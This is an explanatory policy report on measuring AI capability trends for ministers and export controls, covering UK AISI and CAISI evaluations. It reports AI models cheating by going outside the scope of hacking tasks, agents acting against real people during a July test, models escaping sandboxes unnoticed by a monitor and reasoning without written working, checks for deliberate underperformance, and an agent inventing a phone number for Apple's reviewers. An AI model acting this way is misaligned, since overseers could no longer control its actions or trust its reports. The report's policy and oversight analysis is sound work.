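Unlike auditors and prosecutors, who look back at what a developer did, ministers and legislators have to look ahead, because a bill can take a year or more to pass and a programme to replace old hospital software can take longer still. By the time either has an effect, developers will have replaced the models that prompted it, so a minister or legislator needs to know how fast an ability is growing more than whether one particular model has it.

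Suppose today's best models can complete hacking tasks that take a human expert one hour. If that length doubles every d months, then:

Length after t months = 1 hour × 2^(t/d)

If the models' test result doubles every four months, it will reach about 23 hours in 18 months, but if it doubles every eight months, it will reach less than 5 hours. Today's result is the same in both cases, so a minister who saw only that result couldn't tell which outcome to expect.

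Whether this matters depends on the decision. Suppose hospitals need better software before models can do 40-hour tasks, such as taking over a hospital network in the earlier example. The ordinary replacement programme takes 30 months, and a rushed one takes 18 but costs far more. Models are 5.3 doublings away from 40-hour tasks, which means 43 months at the slower rate and 21 at the faster one. The ordinary programme finishes in time only if the doubling time is longer than 30 ÷ 5.3, or about 5.6 months. An estimate is useful to this minister if it could fall on either side of that threshold. Research that moved it from 4.7 to 4.2 months wouldn't help, because the minister would rush the programme anyway.

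The same reasoning applies to a legislator who writes a fixed threshold into a law on safety filings, because if capabilities rise quickly, the law could soon cover ordinary models.

### Measuring a rate of change

The most widely cited measure of this kind is task length, also called the time horizon. METR devised the method. Testers collect a set of tasks and record how long human experts need for each. They run a model on all of them, fit a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the task, and read off the length at which it succeeds half the time. One suitable curve is:

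Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, and b describes how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as h. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability would then have a 15-minute horizon at 80%, so someone comparing one model's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon could mistake progress for decline. If b stays the same across models, both horizons double at the same rate.

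UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, applies the method to hacking. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This estimate holds only for tasks like those in the institute's set, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

UK AISI sets a low cap on tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. But a constant cap doesn't keep elicitation constant, because better software tools get more out of each token. In earlier work, AISI found that with its best tools, a model needed only about 13% as many tokens to match the score it got with ordinary tools. The cap can also distort the trend, because recent models gain disproportionately from extra tokens, and AISI has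 since found that raising the cap changes how fast the frontier appears to move. A tester with enough money should publish one series with fixed tools and a fixed token budget, and a second with the best elicitation available at the time, which a minister worried about well-funded attackers needs.

The human times can bias the trend too. The institute timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It has few timings for its six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. If experts estimated eight hours for tasks that take four, the trend would show one doubling too many for the newest models.

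Small errors in the horizons can become large errors in the rate. Suppose one model has a horizon of one hour and another, released a year later, has a horizon of four, which implies a doubling every six months. If the second figure could be anything from two to eight hours, the doubling time could be anything from twelve months to four. Testers can narrow this range by measuring more models and adding more long tasks. They can also leave out each model in turn and recalculate. When UK AISI did this, its estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At those rates, a one-hour horizon would grow to between 12 and 21 hours in 18 months. The trend therefore doesn't depend on any single model, but the full uncertainty is wider because every recalculation used the same tasks.

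Eventually the models solve nearly all the tasks, and the testers need harder ones. To keep the series going, they should run several models on both the old and new sets before every available model can solve nearly all of the old one. Suppose three models score 2, 4 and 8 hours on the old tasks and 3, 6 and 12 on the new ones. The testers can divide later results by 1.5 and continue the old series. If the new scores were 3, 5 and 20 hours, no single correction would work, and the testers should start a new series and say so.

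Cheating by models can distort a capability trend less visibly. UK AISI counts a run as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of a hacking task or does something the rules prohibit. In July 2026 it reported such behaviour in all its cyber capability evaluations. If testers accept these runs as successes one year and reject them the next, the measured trend changes even if the models' capabilities stay the same. Testers need to apply the same rule to old and new transcripts.

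Even a well-measured horizon is easy to misread. It refers to how long tasks take people, so a model with a 23-hour horizon may finish a 23-hour task much sooner. Models also struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard. Longer tasks aren't necessarily more dangerous, either. The institute's time-horizon tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as finding flaws in web software, so a minister can't use them to predict when a model will be able to shut down a defended hospital. The 40-hour figure in the example needs separate evidence from people who know hospital networks.

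### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 UK AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public account of trends in AI capabilities, for governments, industry and the public. It draws on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems. The report covers hacking, chemistry and biology, work without human direction, abilities that could help a model escape control, safeguards, and effects on society such as political persuasion and emotional dependence.

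| What the institute measured | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks for someone fairly new to the job | Under 9% success in late 2023 | About 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself to other computers | Under 5% success in early 2023 | Over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | Below PhD-level experts in 2022 | Up to 60% above the experts' score |
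| Expert time to find a general way past a model's biology safeguards | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

In the biology result, the experts scored only 38%, so a score 60% higher is about 61%, well short of perfect. A measure of what AI adds to existing tools is probably more useful to a minister. When people without relevant expertise wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, the odds of producing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for those using AI as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

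The length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. The report described this figure as an upper bound on the doubling time, so progress might have been faster. Ministers who used eight months as a central estimate would have underestimated the likely pace.

The report doesn't name the models it tested, and it mostly aggregates the results. This stops readers from treating it as a ranking, and may make developers more willing to cooperate. But the 40-fold rise in the time needed to beat safeguards comes from just two models, and readers can't tell whether one company improved its protections or the institute compared a careless company with a careful one. The report warns that progress on safeguards can look rapid or very slow, depending on the models and the type of misuse.

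The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, leaves out much of that caution. It presents the two-model comparison as an improvement "between model generations", omits the words "upper bound", and describes the hardest hacking tasks as needing up to ten years of experience, when the report says more than ten. None of these slips is serious alone, but a busy minister is much more likely to read the press release than the report.

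The report leaves out several things a minister might want, including a forecast and AI's broader economic effects. The government says the report doesn't assess real-world risk or aim to make policy recommendations. The institute also withholds details of its most dangerous tasks, for good reason.

### The trend in 2026

The eight-month estimate was soon out of date. In February 2026, UK AISI privately estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 had been 4.7 months. At that rate, models reach 40-hour tasks after 25 months, five months before the ordinary programme finishes, which would have changed the minister's decision in the hospital example. The institute published the new figure in May. Officials may have heard it sooner, but a legislator or hospital manager who relied on public sources still had the old estimate for three months after the institute replaced it.

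Two more models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then far exceeded the faster trend. The institute couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a steeper climb, partly because its tasks were no longer hard enough. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the token cap. METR's independent results on software tasks also imply rapid growth, with a doubling every 4.2 months over roughly the same period. The two series share a method and many models, so they could share some errors, but they use different tasks.

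Models can also improve without a new name. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the version the institute had tested before. With so few attempts, chance could easily account for that difference. The later version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

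A minister also needs to know how soon anyone could download a similar model. The institute estimates that open models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability, which is shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. If the gap is four months and the doubling time is 4.7 months, open models are slightly less than one doubling behind. CAISI has separately estimated how far Chinese models lag behind American ones.

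The series has since been interrupted, because the institute paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after its agents acted against real people and organisations during a test in July. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. The institute resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter controls on that access. The controls were clearly necessary, but they may make some tasks harder, so the institute should mark the change on any graph that includes results from both before and after.

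By then UK AISI was also tracking how easily people can supervise AI agents. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down. In May 2026, AISI judged that existing oversight methods largely worked, but listed more than 20 ways they could deteriorate. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that several of the properties these methods depend on are now weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

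*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), gives some of the figures. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. No model the institute had tested before could do this for problems longer than about 6 minutes. In another test, the institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

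The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs across the test. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The 45% is the better measure of capability, because the 16% also reflects the model's willingness to try. Neither figure describes the model that customers use, because the institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

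This trend affects how officials should read the others. In 2025 the institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts for signs that models were deliberately doing badly on tests, and found none in which a model wrote that it intended to. That was moderately reassuring when models had to write down most of their reasoning, but the same result would be much less reassuring now. If a future graph shows no improvement, officials should ask how the testers ruled out the possibility that the model was deliberately underperforming.

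### Did the figures change any decisions?

Before the Trends Report came out, the UK government promised in a factsheet, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the report would inform policy decisions, and said the institute's findings fed into day-to-day work with AI companies and national security bodies. Ten months later, the government funded the subjects that the institute tests. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £415 million for AI security: £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million more for the institute, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for cyber defence. Saskia Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) puts the whole package, including support for British technology firms, at more than £700 million.

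The trend figures may not have prompted the spending, even though it matches the institute's subjects and followed a year of alarming results. The Treasury gave a general reason, that the economy will benefit from AI only if infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand AI-enabled threats. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* attributes the pressure on governments to the security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Those incidents would probably have led to more spending on cyber defence whether the doubling time was four months or eight.

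Ministers' speeches also leave it unclear whether capability trends influence their decisions. In October, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, praised the institute as a brilliant part of the British state and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". But Narayan also said that the public had recently heard extraordinary predictions from AI companies and their employees, and that the government took such warnings extremely seriously. The minister's concern may have come from those warnings rather than from data on capability trends.

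The clearest link between the trend and a policy is in AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). In September the prime minister had committed Britain to work towards standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. The institute says its work on that commitment responds to rapid progress in capabilities, which had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. This is the institute's account of its own work, and the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. It also works with the NCSC, so its measurements may have affected that agency's advice to businesses.

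None of these documents shows that a trend figure changed a decision. Officials had the figures and made decisions that the figures would support. Showing an effect would require a dated record of the options before ministers, which one they preferred, and whether that preference changed when the estimate fell from eight months to 4.7. Such records may exist inside government, but unless officials publish them, outsiders can't tell whether the estimate affected spending.

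This also makes it hard to judge whether the institute is worth its budget. It produces some of the evidence for the problem it is funded to study, so it has a reason to prefer alarming results. There is no sign that it has distorted anything, and its agreement with METR's series offers some reassurance. But it would help if the institute asked officials, before the next estimate, what they would do differently if the result were four months rather than eight.

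### Designing tests for policymakers

In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk based on work at RAND, Kevin Wei (2025) advises evaluators to choose a capability that policymakers care about and can act on, even if it isn't the most worrying one in isolation. The capability should connect to an existing policy tool, such as export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention, or to a promising new one.

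Evaluators then have to choose a method they can afford. Wei orders the methods from multiple-choice questions, through open-ended questions and long, many-step tasks, to trials that measure how much AI helps people do something. Each is more realistic and more expensive than the last. Finally, evaluators have to explain the result to someone who may have only a minute to read it. Wei argues that a number alone isn't enough, because policymakers need to know what it means for a particular risk and what they could do in response. Evaluators should also show the cumulative change, since small increases can add up to a large one without any single model causing alarm.

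The Trends Report does much of this well. It covers many models, includes tests from every part of the ladder except perhaps the bottom, shows change over several years and opens with a short summary. But it doesn't suggest what anyone should do. The institute has good reason to hold back, since a government tester that campaigned for particular laws might lose the trust of developers and of the opposition. It could still attach lead times to its estimates without recommending anything. A minister could use a factual statement such as "At the current rate, models will reach this level in about two years, and replacing hospital software takes two and a half." Given the errors in the press release, the testers should probably also write the one-minute version themselves.

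Wei's advice on choosing capabilities is harder to accept in full. In December 2025, few ministers had an obvious use for a series of results on whether models could copy themselves to other computers. By the following autumn, agents acting outside their instructions had become a political problem. An institute that starts measuring only when ministers become interested has no earlier results for comparison, so it can't tell them how fast the problem is growing. Most of a testing budget should probably follow Wei's rule, with some reserved for abilities that nobody yet knows how to regulate.

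### Open-world evaluations as early warning

A trend line can also miss what is about to happen outside the laboratory. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that standard tests can both overstate and understate what AI can do. Any task precise enough for automatic scoring is also precise enough for developers to train on, which inflates scores. But an agent may also fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability, such as a website asking it to prove that it's human. They propose giving agents a few long, messy tasks in real settings, letting people help with incidental obstacles, and studying the records closely instead of calculating an average.

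In the first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention after it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The trial cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building the app. Nearly all the rest went on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it.

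If an agent can get an app through Apple's review for so little money, spammers may soon submit apps in large numbers, a risk that a coding score wouldn't show a legislator. The researchers told Apple four weeks before they announced the result. Unlike most benchmark scores, their warning gave a particular organisation an obvious job and some time to do it.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that policymakers could use such warnings in the same way, because a new ability takes time to spread and institutions need that time to adapt. A success in these trials, like any other test result, sets only a lower bound on what agents can do, so their claim that the trials can find the upper bound is too strong. They acknowledge that a single trial can't establish how often an agent would succeed or reliably rank models, and that other researchers can't repeat it exactly. They also accept that repeating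 the task a year later gives a poor measure of progress, because by then the agent may find the answer online.

Events in 2026 partly support their argument. The incidents that put pressure on governments resembled unplanned open-world trials, in that agents encountered real systems and investigators later reconstructed what the agents had done. These incidents seem to have attracted more political attention than any doubling time. But the harm had already happened, so they came too late to serve as early warnings. They also did not show how fast capabilities were changing, so a minister who wanted to know how many months remained still needed the trend.

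Open-world trials can cause harm, as UK AISI found in July when it gave its agents internet access. These trials should use tasks whose worst likely outcome is minor, such as a bad app. Evaluators who want to test hacking on real systems need the system owner's permission and someone ready to stop the run.

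## Comparing rival countries' models and deciding what to publish

Governments also track how far one country's models are behind another's. In the United States the job belongs to CAISI, because President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. These comparisons serve decisions that have little to do with any one release:

| Decision | What helps the person making it |
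|---|---|
| Whether to fund a domestic alternative to cheap foreign models | Cost for the same work, and adoption |
| Whether to warn businesses and the public about a model | Resistance to attack and misuse, and censorship |
| How soon to strengthen defences against foreign hackers | Months of lag in hacking ability |
| When to tighten or loosen controls on technology | Months of lag overall, and whether the lag is shrinking |

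A release committee needs almost none of this information, because how dangerous its model is doesn't depend on what a Chinese competitor charges. But a developer that defends a release by pointing to what rivals already offer does need to know how good those rivals' models are.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) used several of these measures at once. It found that Chinese open-weight models had spread widely through the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and perform nearly as well as the best models. It recommended building an American alternative and finding out which models organisations run, since much of the use is hard to track.

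### The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from CAISI's parent institute, gives the main results:

- **Performance:** the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks.
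- **Cost:** one American model did similar work for 35% less on average.
- **Hijacking:** agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.
- **Misuse:** the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for the American models.
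- **Censorship:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.
- **Adoption:** downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, summed this up as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

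The measurements support a narrower claim than Lutnick made. The American lead was real, but a buyer can't tell from "far behind" whether DeepSeek is good enough for the job. CAISI had tested only one Chinese company's models, so it had no evidence about foreign AI in general. Lutnick also left out the growth in downloads, which is hard to reconcile with American dominance. His statement reads as promotion of American business, which is part of the Commerce Department's purpose.

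DeepSeek's 2025 models resisted hijacking poorly, but later tests showed that this weakness was not common to all Chinese models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, although it resisted tailored attacks less well than closed American models did.

The censorship and adoption figures also need careful reading. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps and a derived model that said there was. But the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove such content guidance. Both findings can be true of different models, so a useful warning should name the version tested. It should also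 name the language, because CAISI found that censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, varied by language. Download counts don't measure how much a model is used, because a company may download it once and serve it to a million customers, or never run it at all.

### Turning scores into months

On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, was about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from exam scoring, where it is called item response theory:

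1. Testers run many models on many tasks and record which tasks each one solves. CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks.
2. They fit an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).
3. They convert abilities into points. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.
4. For each country, they keep only the models that beat all its earlier ones, and fit a straight line to those models' points over time.
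5. The lag is the number of months between the American line reaching a given level and the Chinese line reaching it.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance. If 460 points correspond to eight months, American models were gaining about 58 points a month. At that rate, the margin of error on DeepSeek's score, 28 points either way, corresponds to only about two weeks.

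The choice of benchmarks matters far more. The table uses average scores and the same 58 points a month to work out a rough lag from one benchmark at a time. (The odds are successes divided by failures, so a score of 79% means odds of 79 to 21.)

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ratio of odds | Rough lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79% | 74% | 1.3 | 0.8 months |
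| SWE-Bench Verified (published software faults) | 81% | 74% | 1.5 | 1.2 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 46% | 4.4 | 4.5 months |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 32% | 5.2 | 5.0 months |

All four come out below eight months because averaging over easy and hard tasks makes a gap look smaller than it is. But someone who picked the first two benchmarks would report that DeepSeek had almost caught up. DeepSeek did roughly this in its own technical report, where the benchmarks made V4 Pro look about as capable as American models released two months earlier.

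CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of the tasks were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on them. The weighting is still a judgement. CAISI weighted five fields equally, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning benchmark in its results, so that one set of puzzles apparently counted for as much as three mathematics tests on which all the leading models score above 90%.

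Changing the set of tests can also create the appearance of progress. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about level with an American model from December, which suggests a lag of six months rather than eight. Yet GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of DeepSeek V4 Pro on all seven of the non-hacking tests that CAISI reported for both models. The new assessment had dropped abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek had done badly, so some of the two-month gain may come from the change in tests rather than from better models. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by its developer, Z.ai. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower.

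The estimates for hacking differ again. CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with a model from February 2026, four months older. AISI got the same result on short tasks that test specific skills, but on simulated networks, its other type of test, GLM-5.2 matched a model from November 2025, seven months older. A defence planner worried about whole networks should probably assume a seven-month gap, and one worried about someone using a model to find individual flaws a four-month gap.

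Outside estimates cover a similar range. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put China 3 to 12 months behind, in a report translated in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) cites four to six months, according to the translation in Huxiu's *“卡脖子”四年，美国智库终于承认：把中国逼成了最强对手* (2026), but that gap is between open-weight and closed models, not between China and America. The headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months. At the low end, the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes Stanford researchers who thought China had "nearly erased any U.S. lead" across AI research and performance together.

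These differences would matter to an official using a control that takes six months to have any effect. If the true lag is four months, Chinese developers will match today's American models before the control works.

CAISI based its estimate of the lag on models that developers have released. American companies hold stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese companies may too, so the estimate can't show which country's best laboratory is ahead.

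DeepSeek compared better on cost in the second evaluation than in the first. Its V4 Pro was cheaper than the one comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI counted the total cost of tasks that both models solved, which is a better guide for a buyer than the price list. DeepSeek charges more than twice as much as OpenAI for each new token a model reads, but less for each token it writes. By contrast, the think tank found Chinese models up to 17 times cheaper than American ones, so a subsidy based on its figure would be far larger than one based on CAISI's.

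### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
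| ExploitBench, tasks ending in full control of the target | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

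The evaluators called the results preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is much wider than other models'. A difference of a few points on ExploitBench may also be due to the test settings, since CAISI's own report had given GLM-5.2 21% on the same benchmark. Still, Kimi K3 did not achieve full control in any of the 41 tasks. If the tasks are treated as independent, the 95% upper bound on its rate of full control is about 7%, well below the American models' rate of roughly half.

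The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The public learns something about the hosted version from this, but the finding matters less once people can run the model themselves. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights. The useful finding for a hospital's security staff was what the model could do, and they got it shortly before anyone could download a copy.

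Britain's involvement probably also made the assessment more credible, because UK AISI has less reason than the US Commerce Department to flatter American companies. The assessment also covers only scores and their limits.

### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, which set up classified testing of models' hacking ability. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The Journal's unnamed sources linked the decision to growing concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing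 to the president's AI plans.

Rivalry between agencies may have played a part. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) had described a dispute in May over whether advanced testing belonged in the Commerce Department or with the national security agencies. That month CAISI took down its announcement of new testing agreements with three developers. CNN reported that the White House had asked for this because the announcement would conflict with the coming order. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

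Two members of Congress objected, for different reasons. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June. He agreed that the NSA should help protect critical infrastructure, but argued that published findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would still allow some findings to stay secret.

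In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna complained that CAISI had lost two directors since April and no longer published findings on censorship in Chinese models, although the president's plan had asked for them (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He wanted to know by 1 September why officials had blocked the reports and whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. The order can't be the whole explanation for the missing censorship results, since CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro left them out on 1 May, more than a month before the order.

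### What CAISI has published since

The halt was never complete, since CAISI (2026) published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and the Kimi K3 assessment six days later. Both cover Chinese models and leave out cost, adoption and censorship. No public evaluation of another model seems to have followed.

On 8 November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, still had no permanent head, and had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task. So it can still publish methods, but the restriction on test results appears to stand. Outsiders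 can't check the terms of that restriction. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has declined to hand over key documents on its testing framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

### What secrecy protects

The arguments for keeping parts of the White House's testing framework private also apply to CAISI's tasks and to unreleased models. Another reason to keep scores secret is that a ranking of free models by hacking skill could help a criminal choose one. The case for secrecy is strongest for a model like Mythos, whose abilities outsiders can't measure.

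The case for keeping results private is much weaker for open-weight Chinese models. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it, and a foreign intelligence service certainly will. Withholding CAISI's results therefore hides little from capable attackers, but a small business that can't run its own tests gets no warning. Legislators outside the classified briefings don't see CAISI's estimate of how far the models lag, and allied governments can't check their own estimates against it. Without results from CAISI's private benchmarks, a developer's claim to be two months behind would be harder to dispute.

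*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), by the official who established CAISI, argues that safety benchmarks should be public and easy to interpret. CAISI keeps the tasks in PortBench, its software test, private but has published the scores, which is a reasonable compromise between openness and preventing leaks. The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release. That is too soon for careful testing, given that the evidence on Kimi K3 is still thin after a week, but a short first notice and a fuller report a month later would be feasible.

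A fixed rule would also make it harder to publish only the results that suit the government. The Miami Herald reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. CAISI seems to have published only a few of them. If each report had to use the same headings and give a reason for any left blank, readers in May would have seen at once that the censorship results were missing.

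## Capability tests and compute thresholds in export controls

Export-control officials can stop a product from reaching a foreign buyer. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles most of this work. Its officials decide which items need a licence and who may receive them, and judge whether a refusal would change what the recipient can do. In AI, the item could be the chips that train a model, the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which anyone who has them can copy and run), or access to a model that stays on its developer's computers.

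An official can't tell from one model's score whether refusing an export licence would make a difference. Suppose an American model takes control of 80 of 100 simulated networks, and a foreign intelligence service can already download a Chinese model that takes control of 30. Refusing the American model denies the service 50 networks. If a new Chinese model then takes control of 75, refusal denies it only 5, although the American model's score hasn't changed. Officials use the term "foreign availability" for whether the recipient can get something comparable from a source outside the government's control. By most estimates Chinese models are only months behind, so refusing a licence delays the recipient by months at best.

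Refusing a licence also has drawbacks, because foreign customers may switch permanently to other suppliers. Granting one to a trustworthy buyer is still risky because somebody could steal the weights, so the official needs evidence about the buyer's security too, which a capability test doesn't provide.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added a licence requirement for sending abroad the weights of any closed model (one whose weights the developer hasn't published) trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS would normally approve applications for companies based in 18 allied countries and territories and refuse the rest. The rule put no new limits on using a model over the internet. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes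 Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) notes that the threshold was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models then available, so the requirement affected none of them at first.

For a simple network, BIS counted the operations like this:

Operations = 6 × number of parameters × amount of training data

A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would use 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold.

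BIS chose the threshold partly because models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have achieved little. For similar reasons, BIS left out open-weight models. It also meant to exempt any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since a spy has no reason to steal a model when a better one is free.

To apply this exemption, officials would have had to convert the best open model's capability into compute. They would have taken its results on widely used benchmarks and worked out how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations would not have needed a licence. If that number was 3 × 10^26, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been exempt. Developers could have relied on technical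 opinions from the Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, or asked BIS to classify the model.

The exemption rested on a sound principle but used a poor measure. A closed model can do worse than an open-weight one on general benchmarks and still be better at hacking or biology. The conversion to compute also assumed that developers used published training methods, although BIS acknowledged that closed developers had better ones. A developer using those methods could stay under the compute limit, produce a model more capable than any open-weight one, and still be exempt. Comparing the models' dangerous abilities directly would have avoided both problems.

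Critics objected to the rule from the start, mostly because it also rationed chips by country. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the rule could push other countries towards an alternative supply of AI led by China. BIS also claimed authority over closed models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) questions whether foreign developers would know of this claim, let alone comply with it.

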